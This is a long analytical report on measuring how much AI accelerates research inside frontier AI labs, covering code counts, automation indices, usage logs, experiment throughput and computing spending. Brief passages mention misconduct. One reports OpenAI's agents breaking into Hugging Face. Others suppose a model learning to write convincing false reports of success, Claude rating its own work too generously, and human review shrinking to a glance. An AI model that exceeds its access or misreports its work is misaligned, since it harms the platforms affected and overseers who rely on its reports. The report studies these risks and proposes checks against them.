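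The eightfold rise is also evidence about σ. If research required code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output of both, so code could not rise eightfold. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because they would require coding to be more than 23 times faster. Records of how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time would narrow the range further.

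### What does change the answer

The estimate depends much more on the share of the job that was coding and how much of the new code is equivalent to the old. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 8^0.3, or 1.87. The table shows this calculation for three coding shares and three values of M.

| Rise in equivalent code | Coding share 0.3 | Coding share 0.5 | Coding share 0.7 |
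|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (every line counts) | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.29 |
| 4.4 times (allowing for wordier code) | 1.56 | 2.09 | 2.81 |
| 2.5 times (also discounting code of little use) | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.90 |

The middle row comes from METR's first trial. Kwa compared ten developers' completed work on tasks with and without AI, and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. His central estimate was 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4.

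The models in that trial are now old, and Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth in Anthropic's code output per person, which rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and users report that the newer models are not much wordier. This argument is good as long as people still read the code, but Kwa acknowledges that researchers who no longer have time to read it might let it become bloated.

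AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa modelled this by assuming that if AI makes low-stakes coding eight times faster, it makes high-stakes coding only twice as fast. This lowered the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the old coding was low-stakes. Allowing for wordier code as well brought it down to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Some of the new code goes into what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. In a more valuable example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful,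 but without AI nobody would have spent four years on them, so they were probably worth much less than four years of the engineer's usual work.

Researchers may also write code because they enjoy it, but the model assumes that they divide their time in the way that most advances the research. If working with agents is more fun than reading papers, they may code more than they should, and the count will rise while the research suffers. Kwa expects this to get worse as the tools improve.

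He still concludes that uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. It could be higher, partly because his calculation leaves out any help with other work. If AI also increased that other work by a factor of 1.3, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Nate Rush, a lead author of the 2025 trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one number. Rush suggests that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might be nearly useless, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code as before. He also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic divides by the number of people who merged any code in the past year, so the average can change when occasional programmers start or stop contributing. The disagreement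 is mostly about facts that Anthropic could check, for example by having engineers rate a random sample of old and new code changes without knowing their dates.

### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of a rise in code reaches users. They combined public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data to find out when each of more than 100,000 developers began using an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. They then compared how much each person's output changed from their own earlier average.

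The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tool. The autocomplete tool is GitHub Copilot as it was in 2022. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches. The last column also includes agents that work alone.

| What the study counted | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
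| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With all tools, commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The column for all tools adds up estimates from partly different groups of developers, some from 2022 and others from 2025, so it does not describe any one group.

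The supervised agents raised lines of code by a factor of 8.4, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. Kwa's basic formula would convert this to an uplift of about 2.9, yet releases rose by a factor of only 1.2. The comparison is rough because a release can contain more than it used to, and releases come later than the code. The GitHub figures also average each developer's percentage change, which gives great weight to people who previously did little. Commits more than tripled in the least active quarter of developers but rose by 62% in the most active quarter, who probably resemble Anthropic's engineers more closely.

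Wordier code could explain part of the rise in lines, but Demirer and colleagues point out that it should not affect the number of commits or releases. They also checked whether people adopt tools just when they are about to be busy. Adopters of GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, showed no lasting increase in commits, while adopters of Docker, another non-AI tool, showed a lasting increase of 23%. The effects of AI agents were much larger.

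Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code arriving at a stage and the human effort there, well below the 0.5 that Kwa treats as the plausible minimum. If σ were 0.25 in his model, coding at Anthropic would have to be about 270 times faster to produce eight times as much code. The two elasticities describe different things, and Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized. But the gap could also mean that much of Anthropic's new code is worth less than Kwa's model assumes.

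The study covers public projects and could judge quality only indirectly. In three app stores, the number of new apps rose or stopped falling after coding agents appeared, but total use of each month's new apps did not increase. Apple's store received about 100,000 new apps in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the rise in 2025, and a growing share of its new apps attracted almost no users. An AI company has no direct equivalent of an app download for its research. The closest might be the number of new methods that end up in its next model, which is much harder to count than lines of code.

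### When management makes the count a target

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Ten months after the announcement, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2.

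To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and a larger part of the gain came as use increased. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in output across the whole company.

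The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Productive people may use AI more because they have more to do. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted the tools, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. There was also some AI use in the comparison group, where 36 of the 113 developers had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

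The company also offered unusually good conditions, with no limit on spending and many new projects. Developers gained 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues consider this consistent with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers on large, old projects.

A target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces, and He et al. looked for signs of this. The median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Wordier code could still hide some splitting. If AI needed twice as many lines for the same job, a 61-line pull request would do slightly less than a 35-line one did before.

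Other evidence suggests that most of the increase was real work. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, and rose only as each developer started using AI. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, although some fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

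But merged pull requests were no longer comparable with earlier ones. The company had 3.1 times as many to review and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The company kept up by checking less of the code by hand, which the target did not measure.

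He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. They could not measure slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The same problem may affect research code, where a mistake can produce a wrong result without a visible failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that in AI projects, too, people commented less per line of code over time, whether or not the code came from AI.

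The doubling took ten months even with a clear target and generous budgets, so a code count may lag behind what the models can do. The two field studies differ on how far it lags. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of Claude Code rose sharply when a stronger model came out, and they credit the models more than practice. In the other study, He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of practice. They tested for a jump in August 2025, when the company got no new model, and found an effect as large as those of some real releases. If practice matters a lot, code output could keep rising for months after models stop improving, and an outsider might mistake this for faster progress in AI.

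A target for the share of AI-written code would be easier to game than a target for pull requests, because engineers could have AI write code that they would have written just as quickly themselves. Some companies already press staff to use AI, and He and colleagues mention that Coinbase dismissed engineers who refused. A company that wanted the share to look lower could narrow its definition, as the gap between Anthropic's two figures of 80% and 90% illustrates.

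## Indices built from work records and usage logs

The share of code that AI writes leaves out everything else researchers do. To cover the whole job, a company can collect records of its work, sort them into tasks, rate how much of each task AI did, and combine the ratings into one number. Anthropic published an index of this kind on 17 September 2026. OpenAI had released figures from its own usage logs eleven days earlier. Both companies' figures ran to August, so the gap between data and publication was much shorter than for a trial. But the figures mostly measure how much AI does, and are weak evidence of how fast the research would go without it.

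### A list of what AI researchers do

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that lists the tasks involved in about 1,000 American occupations. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) found it too vague for AI research. The first of the 15 tasks it lists for the closest occupation is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which describes almost anything an AI engineer does.

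Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, made its own list of more than sixty tasks in June 2026. The list has six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the work, analysing results and communicating them. Running the work, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of machines working, and keeping the systems that serve users stable.

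Such a list makes it easier to see what other measures miss. Epoch AI points out that the tests behind METR's time horizon include jobs such as adapting a small language model, but nothing like coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. Forecasts based on computing power have a different gap, because nobody knows how much computing power would match the best human researchers. The list also helps identify which tasks a higher benchmark score is relevant to. A higher SWE-bench score, for example, is relevant to writing code but hardly to judging which training method to try at full scale.

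Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up, without changing how the work is done |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
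| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. It also doesn't know which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically. Some tasks may disappear; for example, AI systems might not need to write each other memos. Future systems could also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks wouldn't cover.

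Any total also depends on how Epoch AI divided the work. It split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times, and it divided work that requires research judgement more finely. This is sensible for studying automation, but if AI does least in the work that requires judgement, a simple count will give a lower share of tasks done by AI than a coarser list would.

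### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic rated the automation of its model-development tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 of these tasks from its work records for July 2026, including messages on Slack, its workplace chat service. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

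By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work autonomously. To count as autonomous, an AI system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person.

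The 26% measures the extent of automation, so Ghaffary reads too much into it in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* by calling it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Automation and speedup can differ greatly. In Anthropic's own survey in March 2026, the median researcher reported producing four times as much with AI, although Claude had led less than 1% of the work in February. Even if the true uplift was well below 4, most of it must have come from tasks that people still led. METR heard something similar when it investigated Anthropic later that year. Its November 2026 report, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that AI was accelerating the company's research mainly by assisting people.

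The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. The figure counts only tasks at level 4 or above, so a task that moves from level 3 to level 4 goes from not counting at all to counting in full. If a quarter of the work had moved this way and nothing else had changed, the average level would have risen by only 0.25. Publishing the share of work at every level would show whether AI was also taking on more of the work below level 4.

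The task list's date, July 2026, is another complication. If Anthropic used the same list to calculate the February figure, it rated February's methods on July's mix of work. By July, staff were probably doing more of the tasks that AI had sped up, so the index would give those tasks more weight than they had in February. A fresh list for each month would avoid this, but the index could then rise just because people did more of what AI was already good at.

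Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on which curve is used. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% around the end of 2027, but an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in early 2027. Both forecasts assume that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first quarter, although AI probably took over the easiest tasks first.

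Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly. In November its co-founder Sam McCandlish also promised that within weeks the company would release an analysis of the speed of its internal progress, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That analysis would address the question the index leaves open.

### How weights change the total

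To turn ratings of individual tasks into a share of all work, a company has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a company has 100 tasks. Before AI, 60 of them took one hour each and 40 took ten hours each, for a total of 460 hours. AI now leads 50 of the short tasks and 5 of the long ones. People spend a tenth as much time as before on those 55 tasks and the same time as before on the other 45.

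| Weight given to each task | Calculation | Share that AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| Every task counts the same | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Hours the task took before AI | (50 + 50) / 460 | 22% |
| Hours people spend on it now | (5 + 5) / 370 | 3% |

All three figures are for the same laboratory on the same day. People now need 370 hours for work that used to take 460, so researcher uplift is about 1.24. The 55% would badly mislead anyone who took it for a measure of speed. Weighting by current human hours has a different problem, because as AI gets better at a task, people spend less time on it and its weight shrinks.

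The hours a task took before AI are probably the best of the three, but they are hard to establish for tasks that nobody did then. They are also a poor measure of importance, since an important task, such as choosing a research direction, may take only an afternoon.

If every task has equal weight, the AI-led share also depends on how the company divides its work into tasks. If it split each of the five long AI-led tasks into ten one-hour tasks, there would be 145 tasks instead of 100, and AI would lead 100 of them. The share would rise from 55% to 69% without any change in the work. If tasks were weighted by the hours they took before AI, the share would stay at 22%.

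### Claude as the judge of its own work

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two problems, the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI. Claude may rate its own contributions too generously. If it did so equally every month, the reported share would be too high, but this alone would not explain most of the rise.

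Other errors could grow over time. An agent leaves a detailed record, while a person who works out an idea on a walk may leave none. As staff use more agents, AI's share of the records will grow faster than its share of the work. If a newer Claude model rated the later months, it might also apply the scale differently, which would change the index even if the work had not changed.

Using a separate Claude model to assign the levels gives limited protection against mistakes. If that model relied on the first model's account of how a task was done, it would repeat any mistakes in it. Two copies of a model, or two closely related models, may also misread the same evidence in the same way.

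Anthropic could check Claude's ratings by asking people who do the work to rate a random hundred of the 378 narrowest categories without seeing Claude's answers. At half an hour per category, this would take only 50 hours. Staff might also misjudge AI's contribution, as the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed, but their errors would probably differ from Claude's. Large disagreements would at least show which ratings needed a closer look. Anthropic could also have the current rater reassess the records from February, which would separate changes in the work from changes in the rater.

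### OpenAI's usage logs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applied Epoch AI's categories to the text that coding agents produced for its research staff. In January, most of this text concerned code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

The amount of text is a poor measure of the amount of work. An agent may write thousands of lines to fix a program and one paragraph to recommend which project to drop. The small share for planning therefore doesn't prove that AI has little influence on plans. The rise in monitoring is easier to interpret, since it suggests agents have spread beyond writing code, but the logs don't show whether people used to do that monitoring or nobody did.

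OpenAI also measured how long agents ran. By mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. These figures all measure inputs, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the total. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than such figures do.

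OpenAI's most informative measure is whether agents succeeded. OpenAI had an AI classifier examine sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Between January and July, success rates generally rose within groups of tasks of similar length. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. This makes the result more reliable for the tasks it counted, but vague research problems are probably excluded most often.

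Grouping tasks by length matters because people give agents harder work as the models improve. Suppose that in January researchers delegate 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and the agents succeed on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 84% overall. In July the researchers delegate 50 of each, and the agents succeed on 95% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. The overall rate falls to 72.5%, although the agents do better on both kinds of task.

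Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the verdict itself, and that the evidence was mostly about spending and volume. The first objection is fair. The second gives the success rates too little credit, but they don't settle the matter either, because a system can meet this definition and still need a lot of human direction.

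OpenAI researchers ask other teams for technical support in an internal channel. Posts there declined during 2026, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. One team stopped holding help sessions. This is good evidence that people took their questions to AI, and nobody had set up the channel to measure AI. But the channel covers a small part of research, and posts could also have declined because the company's systems had become easier to use.

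None of these logs contains a comparison group. Researchers at OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, which could have increased their output even with the same agents. Isolating the effect of AI would require knowing what the same people would have achieved with the added computing power and last year's tools.

### What conversation records leave out

Anthropic has much larger logs from its customers. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI at work, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymized transcripts from November 2025, including how complex the task was, how much freedom the user gave Claude, and whether Claude succeeded. The transcripts covered more than 3,000 different work tasks, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, which is consistent with the pattern in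 METR's time horizons.

The index also has a more careful estimate of how much of a job AI can do, which weights each task by how often Claude succeeds and how important the task is to the occupation. A task that Claude attempts often but usually fails therefore adds little. The same approach would improve an index of AI research. But customer transcripts alone can't show what share of a job people give to AI, because they contain only the work people brought to Claude. Anthropic's internal index is better suited to measuring that share because its Slack messages and other records also cover work done without AI.

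Another study by Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It mentions that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this average doesn't measure how much time the tool saves or wastes for researchers.

Model judgments of success are also limited because they are based only on the conversation, which usually ends before anyone knows whether the work was good. A user may thank Claude and discover the next day that an experiment tested the wrong thing, or may leave without comment because everything worked. Linking sessions to later events, such as whether the code stayed in use, would help. OpenAI takes a step in this direction by including only tasks with a known outcome.

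A few measures taken from logs do include a comparison. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared people's choices of the next step in research sessions with a model's choices at the same points. The best model chose better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is evidence about research judgement, which most other measures miss. The result depends on who decides which step was better and on how Anthropic picked the sessions, since a sample with many human mistakes would favour the model. Choosing single steps well also doesn't show that a model could direct a project for a month.

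METR's estimates from its own staff's transcripts also compare the time work took with agents to the time it would have taken by hand. METR treats these estimates as upper limits, and an invented example shows why. If someone works 40 hours a week, 10 of them with agents, and the agent work would have taken four times as long by hand, the speedup factor in the transcripts is 4. The factor for the whole week is only (30 + 40) / 40 = 1.75, because the other 30 hours went no faster. If half of the agent work was of no real use to the research, the factor drops to (30 + 20) / 40 = 1.25. The transcripts are enough to estimate the first figure, but the second requires a record of the whole week, and the third also requires a judgement about what the work was worth.

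### Whether a developer could optimize an index

An index has no answer key that a company could train a model on, but some of its components are easy to inflate. Agent hours rise if staff leave agents running, and the amount of text rises if a model becomes wordier.

Success rates are harder to inflate by accident, but a developer has the sessions and could train on them. Training a model to solve its researchers' actual problems would raise the success rate by making the model more useful. This is a target effect, and the measure would stay accurate. But if the developer rewarded the model for satisfying the classifier, the model might learn to write convincing reports of success, which would be score corruption. Users might not notice this for some time. Counting only outcomes that someone can verify separately, such as a completed training run, reduces this risk.

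A company decides which departments count as AI research, where one task ends and the next begins, and which records to include. Without any training, it could bias the index toward the answer it wants by making many small choices, each defensible.

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 is the most worrying one for a warning signal. At level 4, a person supervises and approves the result. A company that wanted to avoid reporting autonomous research could have a person approve everything after a glance. The work would still be recorded as level 4, even though people had in effect stopped directing it. This could also happen innocently, as staff came to trust the agents and checked them less.

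Recording how many minutes people spend on each completed task would reveal a fall from two hours of review to two minutes, even if the official level never changed. The figure would not show whether the agents had become reliable or the reviewers careless, but an outsider would want to know about either. Companies could also fix the task list, weights and rating model before collecting the data. Whenever they changed any of these, they could publish the index under both the old and new methods for at least one month, so that readers could see how much of a jump came from the change in method.

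## Experiments run, computing use and spending

A company can also measure *experiment throughput*, the number of experiments a team completes in a given time, such as a week. Dividing it by the number of researchers suggests how productive each one is, and dividing it by the computing power used shows how many experiments the company gets from its chips. An experiment in AI research usually means training or testing a model with something changed, so the company's computers already record it.

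OpenAI appears to be the only leading developer that has published data on experiments run. According to The Rundown AI, in August 2026 experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Computing power also grew, so the rise can't all be credited to agents. As with Anthropic's code counts, the average depends on who is included. If ten people run ten experiments each and two others run one each, the average is 8.5. If those two stop, the average rises to 10, although the company runs two fewer experiments.

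### Why more experiments may not mean faster research

The table describes an imaginary laboratory in two different months. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the chips used to train AI models.

| | January | August |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 | 20 |
| Computing used, in GPU-hours | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Experiments | 100 | 200 |
| GPU-hours per experiment | 1,000 | 500 |
| Experiments per researcher | 5 | 10 |
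| Experiments per 1,000 GPU-hours | 1 | 2 |
| Experiments that changed a decision | 30 | 30 |

Throughput doubled by every measure, but the researchers gained no more useful knowledge than before. Perhaps agents ran many small variations on the same idea, or restarted runs that had crashed. Dividing the number of experiments by the computing power used doesn't reveal the problem, because halving the size of each experiment doubles that ratio.

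Smaller experiments are an improvement if they lead to the same conclusions as larger ones, but sometimes they don't. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A laboratory that tested only at the smaller size would have underestimated the transformer's advantage at the larger size by a factor of about four.

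To correct for size, a company would have to log the computing each experiment used, in a unit that adjusts for chip speed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a suitable log, though its aim is to verify that a company has slowed its research. For each research job, the company would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, which agent started the job, and which further jobs it started. An analyst could then count fifty variations on one idea as a single experiment.

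Experiment counts should also label failed runs. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. If a company counts every launch as an experiment, a less reliable agent could raise the company's measured throughput by launching more runs that fail.

Correcting for value is harder. Researchers would have to write down the question and their forecast before each run, and afterwards record whether the run was valid, what they decided because of it, and whether the change ended up in a finished model. The forecast helps because an experiment with a predictable result teaches little. If researchers are already 98% sure of a yes-or-no result, the standard formula for information gives:

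−0.98 × log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 × log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

An experiment with even odds provides 1 bit of information, about seven times as much on average. The formula doesn't measure how important the question is, so someone would still have to judge that. A company could collect forecasts for a random sample of experiments each month, since asking for one before every small run would slow the research down.

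### Does computing or labour limit research?

Chan and colleagues cite several authors who disagree about how much a shortage of computing power limits AI progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu argue that computing power and researchers' thinking are complements in experiments on the most advanced models, so more of one is worth less without more of the other. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate AI progress. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explore how better software alone could keep accelerating progress, as each improved system finds further improvements.

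The disagreement is partly about how large an experiment must be. If researchers have to test an idea at nearly full scale, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would have to wait for chips. If small tests are enough, or if good researchers can reject most bad ideas without testing them, more and better researchers would achieve much more with the same computing power.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing it took to develop each of 36 improvements to pre-training, the first main stage of training a language model, used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that used significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, which suggests that computing is becoming more important. But Barnett concluded that limits on computing alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.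 His list includes only ideas that made it into a model, and companies also use computing on ideas that fail.

The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports on a survey OpenAI ran of its own research staff, with 101 respondents. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

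Taken literally, the answers mean that losing 30% of computing would hurt about as much as losing 40% of the staff, so computing is somewhat scarcer. They also mean that 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 people without them, a factor of 1.67. But nobody had to give anything up, and teams that have reorganized their work around agents might lose more by giving them up than they gained by adopting them.

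The factors that limit research may change as automation advances. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In Anthropic's scenario of AI that fully improves itself, only computing power would limit the pace of research.

Leading AI developers may also find it harder to expand their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. This has let Anthropic and OpenAI increase their computing power faster than the world supply has grown. Once the leading developers use most of the supply, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world can make.

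A company could use its own records to check whether its research is limited by computing or by people. Computing is the limit if important experiments wait days for available chips, and people are the limit if chips sit idle because no experiment is ready. The length of the queue alone would be misleading, because agents can fill any queue with experiments of little value.

### Time, headcount, computing and spending

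Four of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose show how a company uses its staff, computing and money. Each could change as AI takes over more research, but could also change for other reasons.

| Measure | Change that suggests more automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less time doing research tasks directly, more time instructing AI and checking its work | New company priorities |
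| Number of researchers | A fall | A hiring freeze or lack of funding |
| Use of computing | More goes to AI used inside the company, relative to AI used by customers | Weak customer demand or more safety monitoring |
| Computing's share of research spending | A rise | Larger training runs, dearer chips or waste |

New priorities can change how researchers spend their time. At OpenAI, documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as the company hired people and moved existing researchers to this work. The growth sped up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Time records also don't measure mental effort, and an hour checking an agent's reasoning may be more demanding than an hour writing code.

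Outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, but a steady headcount is little evidence that full automation is far off. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because people will still be needed for whatever AI can't do. A company might therefore keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needs very few of them.

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the spread of researchers' performance, because good tools may widen the gap between people who use them well and people who don't. They mention computing budgets as one rough measure. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using about $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was about $7,000, or nearly 12 times as much. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives September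 figures of $1,500 and $11,000, a ratio of 7.3. By October, the figures were $2,400 and $23,000, a ratio of 9.6. OpenAI concluded that its heaviest users were pulling further ahead, but the relative gap has not widened steadily.

The most relevant category of computing is internal inference, which means running finished models for the company's own staff and their agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to computing needs. Both changes could make a company look more automated. Suppose a company uses 40 of its 100 units of computing for training, 10 for internal inference and 30 for customers. If it halves its training and leaves those chips idle, internal inference rises from 10% to 12.5% of the computing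 in use. If monitoring then adds 20% to internal inference, the share reaches 14.6%, although the agents do no more research. Comparing internal inference with customers' use, as Chan and colleagues recommend, removes the effect of the pause but not the effect of the monitoring.

Computing's share of research spending is easy to calculate:

computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

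Suppose a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff and everything else, so computing is 60% of its spending. If the price of chips halves, that share falls to 43%. If AI then takes over enough work to cut the other costs by a quarter, the share rises only to 50%, so it has fallen overall even though automation increased. Valuing computing at constant prices would avoid this problem, but prices may be informative too. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that we would expect computing prices to rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

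### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the company's automation index and also covered agent oversight and computing use. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents would do 90,000 eight-hour days of work every day if they ran around the clock. By OpenAI's latest count, also reported by iXBT, its agents work 5.7 such days per researcher per day. At that rate, Anthropic would need nearly 16,000 researchers to use its agents fully. Its research staff is probably much smaller, so either its people use agents far more than OpenAI's do, or the two companies count differently, for instance by treating an agent's helpers as separate agents.

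The number of agents also doesn't show how busy they are. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If 30,000 agents made a billion decisions between them, each averaged about 45 an hour. Some may have been working on a hard problem, and others waiting for a program to finish.

Anthropic also reported that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, and that the share was about 12% for research driven by AI. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classified computing that equally helped safety and capabilities as capabilities work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) adds Anthropic's caveat that safety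 research usually needs less computing than large training runs. Safety could therefore take a much larger share of researchers' time than of computing.

A single week is a small sample. If a training run that uses 40% of research computing ends and its chips sit idle, safety research's share of the computing in use rises from 6% to 10% without any more safety research. If research computing triples and safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, safety research gets twice as much computing as before.

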